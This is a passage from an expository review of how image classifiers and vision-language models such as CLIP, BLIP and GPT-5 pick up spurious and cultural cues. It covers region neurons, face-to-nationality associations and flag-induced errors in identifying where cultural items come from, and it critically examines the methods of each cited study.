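The symbol ∘ means that the multiplication is entry by entry. The entries of u(x) add up to the logit, apart from the constant b_c. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the directions v_1, v_2 and so on in which these lists vary most from one photograph to another. If ū is the average list for the label, component l contributes

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((u(x) − ū) · v_l)

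and the logit is the sum of these contributions plus a constant:

z_c(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

Suppose the constant for "hummingbird" is 5. A picture of a bird feeder with no bird might get 4 from a component that represents feeders and −1 from all the others together. Its logit would be 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, and half of that would come from the feeder.

The program generates an image for each of the 128 components that vary most and keeps the ten whose images the network most confidently assigns to the label. A person looks at these images, the five training photographs with the highest contribution from each component, and heat maps. They mark a component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the labelled object, the photographs consistently contain that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlight it. This took about 45 seconds per label, or 13 hours for all of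 ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained across 230 labels.

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched Open Images for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four different classifiers all labelled some photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird", some of graffiti "freight car" and some of leaves "koala". These errors are stronger evidence than a heat map, and they avoid a problem with copy/paste tests, where the pasted patch covers part of the picture. A direct association between leaves and the label is a simpler explanation for the koala error than a link through Australia, where both koalas and eucalyptus trees live.

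One of the cues was a national symbol, the American flag, which the network labeled "flagpole" even in pictures without a pole. A flag is a group cue by the definition used here, but the network may respond to any large flag, or just to stripes. A person names the cue after seeing a handful of examples, and in a dataset dominated by American photographs, most of the flags in those examples will be American. Testing the network on pictures of other countries' flags would show whether "American flag" is the right name for the cue.

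The team turned 100 of the cues into a test set with 75 pictures for each. They scored models on how well each model separated these pictures from real examples of the label (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). ConvNeXt-L, a modern network, averaged 0.80 when trained only on the usual ImageNet photographs. It averaged 0.91 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate labels for things such as flags and bird feeders. The test includes only pictures that at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified, so the scores are useful for comparing models but do not show how often a classifier mistakes an ordinary bird feeder for a hummingbird.

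### Starting from the errors

The method in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) needs labelled photographs and a record of which ones the network got wrong, but not access to the network's activations. For each label, the method fits a linear classifier to find the direction in CLIP's image-text space that best separates the network's errors from its correct answers. It returns this direction, the photographs furthest along it, and the captions that fit it best.

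The program chooses a caption by comparing a specific phrase with a general one. If c is CLIP's list of numbers for "a photo of a person with a moustache" and r is its list for "a photo of a person", the program measures how closely (c − r)/‖c − r‖ matches the failure direction. Subtracting r removes what all the photographs have in common.

The team tested the method on a network that had learned to judge age from photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test photographs but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. On ImageNet, the method showed that a network relied on a person holding the fish when recognising tench.

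A failure direction does not distinguish between a spurious cue and a rare type of object. The team removed most of the photographs of one kind of animal from each broader label, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals", and the method's top caption named the rare kind for 80% of the labels. A caption such as "Indian groom" would therefore not show whether the network had a stereotype or had just seen few Indian grooms. The direction also lies in CLIP's space, and CLIP learned from captions that name countries, so the method can describe an error in terms of a country even if the tested network does not represent countries.

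A person must supply the candidate captions, so the method can only name causes that someone has thought of. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, remove this limitation. In their method, Bias-to-Text, a captioning model describes the photographs that a classifier got wrong, and a second program extracts the most common keywords. CLIP then gives each keyword a score:

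score = average similarity to the wrongly classified photographs − average similarity to the correctly classified ones

The word "bird" scores close to zero for a waterbird classifier because it fits both groups. "Bamboo" scores high because the classifier often fails on waterbirds in front of bamboo. In this test, the keywords' scores had a correlation of −0.95 with the classifier's accuracy on matching photographs.

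For an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street, the method returned the keywords "fire" for stoves, "hole" for toilet seats and "cave" for wardrobes. The first two describe real differences, since some stoves have an open fire and squat toilets have no seat. They suggest that the classifier had not learned to recognise these types of object, rather than that the fire itself caused a wrong label. "Cave" is more dubious. The researchers explain that wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark places that resemble caves, so the word may be the captioning model's mistake. Anyone who uses the keywords therefore has to look at the photographs before drawing conclusions about the homes or the classifier.

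### Explanations for a user who suspects nothing

Saliency maps and concept directions are supposed to help people notice problems like these. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do. The team trained networks on X-rays and on pictures of dogs, and added a cue (a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures for one label. A network counted as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures made it choose that label more than 85% of the time. For normal networks, the figure was below 10%.

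The researchers compared saliency maps, TCAV and a method that lists the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew the cue and examined pictures that contained it, the maps usually highlighted the tag or the stripes. The maps were much less reliable for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for normal networks that did not use it, which would cause false alarms.

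TCAV detected the tag and the stripes only when someone tested them as concepts. The scores for other concepts did not reveal that anything was wrong. Someone who tests a classifier only for ethnicity and national dress would likewise miss a watermark.

In one study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who weren't warned about possible cues, the median rating for the faulty network was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Only the group that was warned and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

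Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people notice. They criticised the earlier measurements as hard to interpret, with some reason. In the bone-age task, most of the maps from faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 on ordinary X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues call values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, yet concluded that the maps did not reveal the fault.

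Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether a faulty or normal network had produced it. When the cue was a small square, the classifier was right 80% of the time for saliency maps and 89% for lists of influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% of the time for saliency maps of pictures that had the affected label but not the square.

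This shows that the information is present, but the classifier learned from thousands of explanations of networks with the same cue, each marked as faulty or normal. A person examining one ImageNet classifier has no such collection. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the earlier warning still applies to someone looking for unknown cultural cues.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

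Li and colleagues tested how well cues can be removed when a dataset contains more than one. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars had a matching background, and 95% stood next to a matching object, such as a stop sign for city cars or a cow for country cars. The test pictures included every combination of car, background and object equally often.

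One of the repairs gives extra weight to the groups of training pictures on which the network does worst. To form the groups, someone has to label the cue in each picture. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the background, the object or both did not match the car.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
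| Groups based on background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Groups based on object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Groups based on both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the harm from an unusual object, and correcting for the object doubled the harm from an unusual background. This happened because 95% of the pictures in a group with the same car type and background still contain the matching object, so the network can reduce its penalty by relying on the object instead.

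The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three photographs. Training with random watermarks reduced the effect to 14 points but barely changed the reliance on backgrounds (a gap of 5.3 points instead of 5.2).

If the same thing happens with cultural cues, balancing skin colour across ImageNet's labels could make a network rely more on jerseys to recognise basketball, and removing noodles from the photographs of woks could make it rely more on chopsticks. After a repair, researchers should therefore test the other cues as well as the one they targeted.

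Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, it reduced the losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But someone must first identify every cue and find a way to alter it without changing the rest of the picture. This is easy for a watermark, but altering skin colour or dress raises the same problem that made the basketball photographs hard to match.

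## How vision-language models link people and places with countries

Unlike ImageNet classifiers, CLIP learned from captions, which often name countries. Researchers have found individual neurons in it that respond to a country's name, its buildings and the faces of its people. CLIP could therefore plausibly make errors by associating an image with a culture and then inferring the label from that culture, but the existence of a country neuron doesn't show that it caused any particular error.

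### What captions teach CLIP

During training, CLIP computes the cosine similarity s_ij between the lists of numbers for image i and caption j in a batch. The penalty for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where τ is a small number that magnifies the differences between similarities. This is the penalty of a fixed-label classifier, with the captions in the batch taking the place of the labels. A second penalty works the other way round, with the images as the options for each caption.

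Suppose a batch contains two photographs, captioned "a market in Ghana" and "a market in Peru". A network that recognises only markets gives both captions the same score for the Ghanaian photograph. If we ignore the rest of the batch, the correct caption gets a probability of 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If the network also picks up evidence of the country that raises s/τ for the correct caption by 2, the probability rises to 88% and the penalty falls to 0.13. Training therefore rewards CLIP for using anything in the picture that helps identify Ghana.

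The word "Ghana" appears in captions of maps, flags, football teams and portraits. These pictures look very different, but the model must place each one close to a caption that contains the same word. It can do this by giving their representations a shared component that points in the direction of "Ghana". The different cues then all contribute to that component, in the network's final output if not in an earlier layer.

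This creates a route from a culture to an ordinary label. Let c be a direction of length 1 that distinguishes captions about China from other captions. If i is the list for an image and t the list for the caption "a photo of a wok", both scaled to length 1, their similarity splits into two parts:

i · t = (i · c)(t · c) + everything else

The first part is positive when both the image and the label lean towards China. In an invented example, a photograph with a Chinese shop sign has i · c = 0.1, while t · c is 0.3 for "wok" and 0.05 for "frying pan". The shared direction adds 0.03 to the score for "wok" and 0.005 to the score for "frying pan". With τ = 0.01, this difference of 0.025 multiplies the odds of "wok" against "frying pan" by about 12. Whether real woks show a similar effect depends on the directions CLIP has learned.

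### Neurons for regions of the world

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, focusing on a mid-sized one called RN50-x4. For each neuron, they looked at images a program generated to activate it, and at the photographs and images of written English words that activated it most. In a sample of 50 neurons, they could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% remained unexplained.

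Some of the interpretable neurons represent regions of the world. A typical region neuron responds to the names of the region's countries and cities, its architecture, well-known public figures, distinctive clothing, wildlife and script, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on a world map, even if the map has no labels.

To estimate how common region neurons are, the team counted those whose five most activating words were all geographic. RN50-x4 had 64, or 2.5% of the layer. This count misses neurons that respond to words that only imply a region, such as "hockey" for Canada, so the team put the share at about 4%, or up to 8% under a looser definition. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere to the US West Coast. All the models had a neuron for Australia, but not all had one for the United Kingdom. RN50-x4 had three for different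 parts of Africa, but Africa accounted for only about 4% of its region neurons, although about 15% of the world's population lives there.

With TCAV, a researcher chooses the example photographs, and any flaw in that choice becomes part of the concept direction. Region neurons avoid this problem because they form during training, but a person still has to name them, and the name can be wrong. One neuron responded to "Philadelphia", "Philippines" and "Philip", which share little apart from their spelling. Another responded to angels, the words "Los Angeles" and California on a map. A researcher who saw only its response to the map might have called it a California neuron.

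Even so, a surface feature can't easily explain the range of cues these neurons respond to, because the texture of an unlabelled map doesn't resemble a face or the written name of a country. The best explanation is that the neurons represent something like a region. Earlier evidence from ImageNet classifiers could not establish this kind of representation.

### What a region neuron responds to in ordinary photographs

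The photographs that activate a neuron most may be unusual, so Goh and colleagues studied one African neuron across its full range. They collected more than 400 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories without knowing the activations. (The article calls this the East Africa neuron, but the word it responds to most strongly is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.)

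The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images about ethnicity. The team suggests that a person's ethnicity is weak evidence for a region but visible in nearly every picture of people, whereas a flag is strong evidence but rare. The British flag, the Tesla logo and people of non-African descent made the neuron's activation negative.

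In everyday photographs, then, this neuron may carry information about people's appearance more often than about Ghana. If it contributed to a wrong label, the error could look like an inference through a country even though skin colour or facial features had activated the neuron. The two explanations overlap because the same neuron represents both the group and the place.

The categories show which images are common at a given activation level, but not how strongly most pictures of African people activate the neuron. Pictures that barely activate it would score near zero, where they would be hard to notice among a vast number of unrelated images.

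The team found that CLIP recognises Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script and activates the matching region neurons, but found no case in which it understood a word in a non-Latin script. A Chinese shop sign should therefore activate CLIP's representation of China whatever is written on it, which is useful for testing. The strokes of the characters alone could still raise a score, as they did for cartons, but the Chinese watermark had a smaller effect on CLIP than on ImageNet classifiers.

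### Terrorism, immigration and feeling "pressured"

Some neurons linked regions with ideas in ways the team described as "Americentric or even racist". A neuron for immigration responded to Latin America, and a neuron for terrorism responded to the Middle East.

To check that this was not a quirk of single neurons, the researchers recorded the model's activations for images of written words and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. The activations for "Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with those for "Muslims", higher than with those for any other word that did not contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, but mostly because both images showed black letters on a white background.

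These measurements show an association inside the model, but CLIP might not describe a photograph of a Muslim family in terms of terrorism, because a photograph activates many other neurons that may make other descriptions more likely.

A study of emotion words comes closer to the model's output. The score for an image and a text is approximately

score = (x_img · W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img holds the activations of the neurons, x_text is the list of numbers for the text, and W is a fixed table of weights. For any phrase, the list W x_text gives the weight of each neuron. Goh and colleagues computed these weights for phrases such as "I am feeling pressured" and looked for the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from another. One of the neurons for "pressured" detected Asian culture.

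This is the closest match to inference through a culture in the evidence on CLIP's neurons. A picture with Asian cues activates the neuron, which has a positive weight for a phrase that has nothing to do with Asia. The size of the effect is unknown because the formula leaves out part of the network and the team removed some neurons from the published lists by hand. A neuron can also distinguish "pressured" from other emotions well without adding much to the score of an ordinary photograph.

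### Changing a neuron and watching the output

The direct way to test whether a neuron affects CLIP's labels is to change its activation and leave everything else alone. Goh and colleagues did this for emotion words by giving the network a blank image and raising the activation of the most important neuron for each published emotion. They confirmed that the score of the corresponding word went up. They report no such test for the region neurons as a group. The study therefore shows that CLIP represents regions, but not how much those representations affect its labels.

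A blank image is also an easy case, because even a weak neuron can change a score when nothing else in the picture affects it. In a real photograph, the rest of the image also influences the score. A more informative test would be to lower the activation of a China neuron in photographs of noodles in a frying pan and measure how far the score for "wok" falls compared with the score for "frying pan".

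Later work showed that this kind of intervention can change what a model writes. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) studied a language model that writes captions using information from images. Some of its neurons responded to particular things in an image, and changing their activations could remove those things from the caption. The same method could test a neuron for a country, or Dreyer and colleagues' "Indian person" neuron, which mattered for the label "ox".

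Goh and colleagues suspected that written words could make CLIP mislabel an image, because many of its neurons respond both to a thing and to its name. To test this, they wrote short texts across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the label changed to the one they intended.

| Text | Intended label | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
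| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

A cue can raise the score of a label it does not resemble, as dollar signs do for "piggy bank". The team found this attack by noticing that a neuron for piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, so the effect apparently runs through that neuron. Another neuron could similarly connect a flag with a dish. But the experiment changed only the input, so it does not prove that the piggy bank neuron caused the effect.

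### Faces without a background

The region neurons respond to faces along with many other cues, so researchers need photographs without flags, buildings or food to find out what CLIP associates with faces alone. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used neutral-expression pictures from the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 portraits of volunteers recruited in the United States who stated their own race or ethnicity. The volunteers all face the camera in front of a white background.

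The two researchers tested CLIP and two later models, SLIP and BLIP. They adapted a psychological test that measures how easily people pair faces with words for their own group or for outsiders. Their "we" list contained eight words, including "we", "our", "familiar" and "here". Their "they" list included "they", "other" and "there". For an image x, the model's association is

s(x) = average similarity of x to the "we" words − average similarity of x to the "they" words

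The effect size d compares two groups of images:

d = (average s for White people − average s for the other group) / standard deviation of s

A positive d means the "we" words fit the White volunteers better. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Model | White and Asian | White and Black | White and Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.45 |
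| SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

Only the comparison with Asian people gives a similar result in all three models. Even with an effect of 0.5, the two groups' scores overlap a lot. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen White person scores higher than a randomly chosen Asian person about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no association.

Words such as "familiar" and "here" measure nationality only indirectly, because they do not name a country. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), the same two researchers tested whether CLIP matched images of people more closely to "a photo of a person" or to labels that also named a race or ethnicity. The plain label was the closest match for 47.9% of White people, but for at most 5.0% of people who were Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, or Latino or Hispanic. If CLIP tends to match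 descriptions that do not mention race to White people, some of the "we" effect may come from that tendency rather than from a link between White people and America.

Wolfe and Caliskan tested three vision-language models with phrases about American identity. All three associated "someone who is patriotic" more with White people, and "an immigrant to America" more with the other groups. They associated White people less with treating people of all backgrounds equally. Earlier psychological studies had found the same three patterns in people.

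### "Is this person an American?"

BLIP can also answer questions, and its answers differed far more between groups. When asked whether the person in the portrait was an American, it answered "yes" for 97% of White volunteers, 68% of Black volunteers, 61% of Latina/o volunteers and 3% of Asian volunteers. When asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers. For the other groups, it named a US state more than 97% of the time.

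The split of 97% to 3% is too large to be a slight leaning exaggerated by a forced choice between yes and no. If two bell curves are half a standard deviation apart, a single cut-off can produce at most about 60% "yes" in one group and 40% in the other. A split of 97% to 3% requires curves almost four standard deviations apart. The question-answering version of BLIP must therefore link looks with "American" much more strongly than the test with "we" and "they" suggests.

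The portraits also rule out most of the confounders in the basketball photographs, because they show no arena, ball or jersey with writing on it. Hairstyle, clothing and make-up could still differ between the groups, but it is hard to see how they could produce a gap this large if the face itself had no effect.

The result shows that the model associates how people look with countries. Because the answer "China" is itself the name of a country, a direct link between certain faces and that word would be enough to produce it. The result therefore does not establish that the model links faces to unrelated labels through a country.

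BLIP's captions for the same portraits mentioned race or ethnicity for up to 36% of the Asian people and up to 18% of the Black people, but never for a White person.

Wolfe and Caliskan then tested the association in the other direction, from text to image. They used CLIP to guide an image generator, which altered each portrait to fit the phrase "an American person". In portraits of Black people, the forehead became 35% brighter after 80 steps. This shows that the association can change a generated picture. CLIP's default person may already be White, so a comparison with the change produced by "a person" would show how much of the effect comes from the word "American".

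### Associations that match the census

Some links between looks and places are accurate. For each US state and the District of Columbia, Wolfe and Caliskan ranked 432 portraits, 108 from each of four groups, by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" that state. They then compared the mix of groups in the top 108 with the 2019 census. The census explained 74% of the variation in CLIP's results, 54% in BLIP's and about a third in SLIP's. CLIP was also trained on the most data (400 million image-text pairs), followed by BLIP (129 million) and SLIP (15 million).

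CLIP has therefore learned associations about where people live that are true, at least on average. They are still not a safe basis for judging one person, because a model that predicts someone's state from their face is applying a generalisation about a group to an individual.

For most states, the models returned a larger share of Asian and Black people than live there, and a smaller share of White people. Wolfe and Caliskan took this as a sign that the models reflect attitudes and not just population figures. A simpler explanation is that each group made up a quarter of the portraits, so a model that ignored the state's name would return about 25% from each group. That would over-represent Asian and Black people, who make up about 6% and 13% of the US population.

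The number of Black people that CLIP returned for each state had a correlation of 0.64 with White residents' scores on a test of racial bias. The actual Black share of the population had a correlation of 0.60 with the same scores. With only 51 data points, a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Which country a face is matched with

The portraits show a link between White people and America, but provide little evidence about the rest of the world. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) tested four models, ALIP, LACLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, on FairFace, a collection of face photographs. It grouped the people as East Asian, South Asian, White, Middle Eastern, Latino or Black. Each model compared a photograph with phrases such as "A person from China", and the country in the most similar phrase counted as the model's choice.

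BLIP-2 matched 67% of the White people with the United States and 80% of the Black people with the Democratic Republic of Congo. OpenCLIP most often matched Black people with Ethiopia and Brazil. LACLIP's matches were spread more evenly across countries.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers drew up a separate list of eight to ten countries for each group. The list for Black people contains the Congo, seven other African countries, the United States and Brazil. Every country in a group's detailed results comes from that group's list. If the models could choose only from these lists, the test could not show whether they link Black people with Africa, only which of the listed countries they chose most often.

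Even that preference may depend little on the face. Some phrases have a high similarity to almost any picture of a person. If "a person from the Democratic Republic of Congo" is such a phrase for BLIP-2, the model would also match it with photographs of White people if it were among the options. Testing every group's photographs with the full list of countries would reveal this. One could also subtract each phrase's average similarity over all the photographs, as Goh and colleagues did with their pictures of words.

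Madasu and colleagues then added traits to the phrases, as in "A lazy person from" a given country, and recorded the country that each model chose most often. They concluded that BLIP-2 overwhelmingly associates all negative traits with the Congo when the person is Black. Their own results tell a different story:

| Trait | BLIP-2's top country for Black people | For South Asian people |
|---|---|---|
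| Honest | Ethiopia (71%) | Bhutan (83%) |
| Hardworking | DR Congo (91%) | Bhutan (83%) |
| Criminal | DR Congo (86%) | Bhutan (86%) |
| Lazy | Ethiopia (72%) | Bhutan (99%) |
| Dangerous | Ethiopia (57%) | Bhutan (91%) |

In BLIP-2's results for Black people, the Congo came first for both "criminal" and "hardworking", with a wider margin for "hardworking", and Ethiopia came first for both "honest" and "lazy". For South Asian people, Bhutan came first for eleven of the twelve traits, good and bad alike, and Sri Lanka came first for "talented". BLIP-2 clearly favours a few countries, which is a fault, but its choice hardly depends on whether the trait is good or bad. To show that a model links a country with crime, a researcher would have to hold the country constant and compare "a criminal person" with "an honest person" for the same photograph.

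### Recognising a country from a holiday photograph

Another way to test what a model has learned about countries is to prompt it to say where a photograph was taken. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test using Country211, a set of 21,100 photographs with GPS coordinates, 100 from each of 211 countries and territories. The test covered models that answer in sentences, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and several open models. Newer models may well score higher.

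The models either named the country freely or chose from a list. In one version of the list, the wrong options were four random countries. In the other, they were neighbours or countries with a similar culture. The figures are averages over the models, in per cent:

| Region | Free answer | Similar options | Random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
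| North America | 41.9 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 69.7 | 68.0 |
| All regions | 27.7 | 63.1 | 76.1 |

The models scored well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so they have learned a great deal about what countries look like. When they had to answer without options, they did worst in Central America and Central Africa. Similar options made the task harder on average but made no real difference in Central America, which suggests that the models' wrong answers there are usually distant countries rather than neighbours.

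When the models were wrong, they tended to name the United States, India or Brazil. They often placed photographs from Africa and rural South America in India. Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards countries that are common in the training data, rather than towards the West as a whole.

The over-prediction also inflates some scores. Suppose a model answers "India" for 800 photographs, including 90 of the 100 that come from India. Its accuracy on Indian photographs is 90%, but only 11% of its "India" answers are right. Over-prediction like this could partly explain South Asia's high score. Scores are also difficult to compare between regions, because identifying the country is harder in a region with many small, similar countries than in one with a few distinctive ones.

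A model that labels a village in Malawi "India" might associate poverty or dirt roads with India, which many people would recognise as a stereotype. But it might also be making the best guess from its training data. If a photograph fits two countries equally well, and the training data contained ten times as many photographs from one, a well-calibrated model gives that country a probability of 91%, by the same arithmetic as in the basketball example. The test set contains equal numbers of photographs from each country, so a guess that worked well in training looks like a bias here. To separate the explanations, one could change only the apparent wealth of the village and see whether the model became less likely to answer "India".

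Kadiyala and colleagues sorted the photographs into nine kinds of content. Exterior architecture and writing in the local language helped the models most. Removing the colour or rotating the picture lowered accuracy for all nine kinds, especially architecture, writing and clothing. Because these changes affect the whole picture, they show that colour and orientation matter but not which object the model relied on. The researchers also asked the models to list up to six features that had influenced their answer. Such lists can suggest hypotheses, but a model can list the temple in a photograph even if it relied on the people in front of it.

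The language of the question changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points. Asking in Portuguese made the models better at recognising Brazil but worse at recognising Portugal.

Results on Country211 show that the models contain usable information about countries and use it to answer. This is appropriate for the task, because a building is legitimate evidence of where a photograph was taken, though it would be a spurious cue to the character of the person standing next to it.

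### The same person in another setting

Testing whether a setting affects judgements about people requires keeping the person the same and changing the setting. Howard, Su and Fraser built a collection of nearly 60,000 images for this purpose in 2026, called Cultural Counterfactuals. Each set of images shows the same person in different cultural settings. Wolfe and Caliskan had done the reverse, showing different people against the same white background.

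The collection covers religion, nationality and socioeconomic status, which are often hard to infer from a portrait alone. Most earlier research on bias concentrated on more visible traits, such as gender, race and age, according to *Cultural counterfactuals*, a summary from Thoughtworks, the technology company where Howard works. The summary reports that models also show stereotypical bias for the less visible traits, and that the bias usually grows when the visual information is ambiguous. This would make sense if the setting adds a modest amount of evidence, which matters most in doubtful cases.

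Suppose a model estimates the same woman's salary at $60,000 when she is pictured in one setting and $45,000 in another. Her face is the same in both pictures, so it cannot explain the difference. With only one woman, the gap might come from an editing accident, such as a shadow across her face. If the gap persists across hundreds of people and several versions of each setting, the setting must be affecting the estimate. Studies of the model's neurons or similarity scores cannot establish this unless they also test its output.

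The comparison depends on how well the editing preserves the person. An image generator that changes the background may also lighten the skin or alter the clothes, as the CLIP-guided generator did with portraits of Black Americans. Comparing the face and clothing in each pair before using it would catch the larger changes. A second check is to place the same person in two settings from the same country. If the estimates differ as much within a country as between countries, nationality probably doesn't explain the differences.

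Even a well-controlled comparison doesn't show which part of the setting the model used. A street in Lagos and a street in Stockholm differ in light, building materials and apparent wealth as well as in country. The model may have a representation of Nigeria that lowers its salary estimate, or it may associate unpaved roads with low pay in any country. Lowering the activation of a region neuron while the model processes the Lagos picture would test the first explanation, and adding an unpaved road to the Stockholm picture would test the second.

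## Dishes, clothes and instruments shown with the wrong flag or the wrong person

Cultural Counterfactuals can only measure how a model's estimate of a stranger's salary differs between settings, because there is no right answer to compare the estimate with. The origin of a dish or a musical instrument, however, is usually known, so several teams have shown models such objects with the wrong flag, on the wrong street or next to a person of another ethnicity, and counted the wrong answers. Their results also raise the question of whether it is a mistake for a model to treat a flag as evidence.

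### How ConfusedTourist pairs objects with countries

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, by Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, introduces a test set called ConfusedTourist. It starts with photographs of 243 cultural items from 57 countries: 181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 musical instruments. Altered versions show the same items with a flag, a landmark or both from another country, bringing the total to 5,451 images.

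The team chose the other country in two ways. The first used the distance between the centres of countries, so the nearest country in the collection made a "hard" pair and the farthest an "easy" one. The second compared written descriptions of the items. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, and the item of the same type with the highest cosine similarity made the hard pair. For example, the description of lemper, an Indonesian rice snack wrapped in a leaf, is similar to that of Japanese sushi. The picture takes only the country from the second item, so lemper might appear with a Japanese flag but not with sushi.

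Irawan and colleagues added the flags and landmarks in two ways. The simpler was to paste a flag into the top right corner or a landmark into the bottom left, much as Carter and colleagues pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. Each pasted image was at most 20% of the picture's width and height, so it covered at most 4% of the area. For the other method, they had an image generator redraw the item in a setting from the other country, with instructions to keep the item intact.

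The researchers tested 14 model settings, eight from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families and six from open models. Each model had to give the item's original name and the country it "originally comes" from.

### What flags and landmarks did to the answers

Pasted flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4% and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9%. Blended images lowered accuracy by an average of 17.34%, compared with 8.43% for pasted ones. A flag and a landmark together lowered accuracy by no more than the sum of their separate effects.

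The 18.4% figure must be some kind of average, because individual losses were much larger. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists the results for each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in naming an item's country of origin fell from 65.4% to 34.1% when the item was shown with the flag of the nearest country.

To find out whether the cue was responsible for the wrong answers, Irawan and colleagues defined distraction likelihood:

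D = P(the answer names the inserted country | the country answer is wrong)

If a model gets 50 of 100 countries wrong and 38 of those answers name the inserted country, D is 76%. D doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, so a model with only two errors would score 100% if both named the flag's country. Multiplying D by the error rate gives a more useful number, the share of all answers that name the inserted country. The table shows this calculation for pasted flags, in percentages, using the pairs based on distance.

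| Model | Correct, no cue | Correct, distant flag | Names distant flag's country | Correct, neighbour's flag | Names neighbour's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 64.5 | 12 | 49.8 | 38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4 | 51.7 | 28 | 35.1 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.5 | 21 | 34.1 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 37.1 | 42 | 31.4 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3 | 34.6 | 56 | 19.4 | 77 |
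| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9 | 10.4 | 84 | 8.1 | 87 |

Qwen3-VL-8B named the flag's country almost regardless of the object beside it. GPT-5 with high reasoning rarely did so when the flag's country was far from the object's, but often did when it was a neighboring one.

Some of the wrong answers counted in the last column would occur without any flag, because a model that mistakes a dish's origin will often choose a neighbouring country. The tables do not give distraction likelihood for the unaltered photographs, but the photographs with pasted landmarks are a rough substitute, since the landmarks hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5 with high reasoning named the neighbour in about 14% of its answers when the picture included that neighbour's landmark, and in 38% when it included the flag. The flag therefore probably accounts for at least 24 percentage points.

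Models also get origins wrong when nobody has inserted a misleading cue. *Pothen* (2026) tested models on museum objects, including an American butter dish from 1885. One model labelled it European, another Japanese and a third Chinese, apparently going by its style.

The larger effect of the blended images is harder to interpret, because the generator may have altered the item. Irawan and colleagues rated 130 blended images at 4.49 out of 5 on average, but their scale mainly measures how natural the picture looks and doesn't cover whether a garment still has the right embroidery. When the generator added a distant landmark, GPT-5 with high reasoning lost 13.6 percentage points of accuracy, yet only about 8% of its answers named the landmark's country. At least 6 points of the loss must therefore come from answers naming other countries, which would be expected if some items had become harder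 to recognise. The pasted flags avoid this problem because they leave the item untouched.

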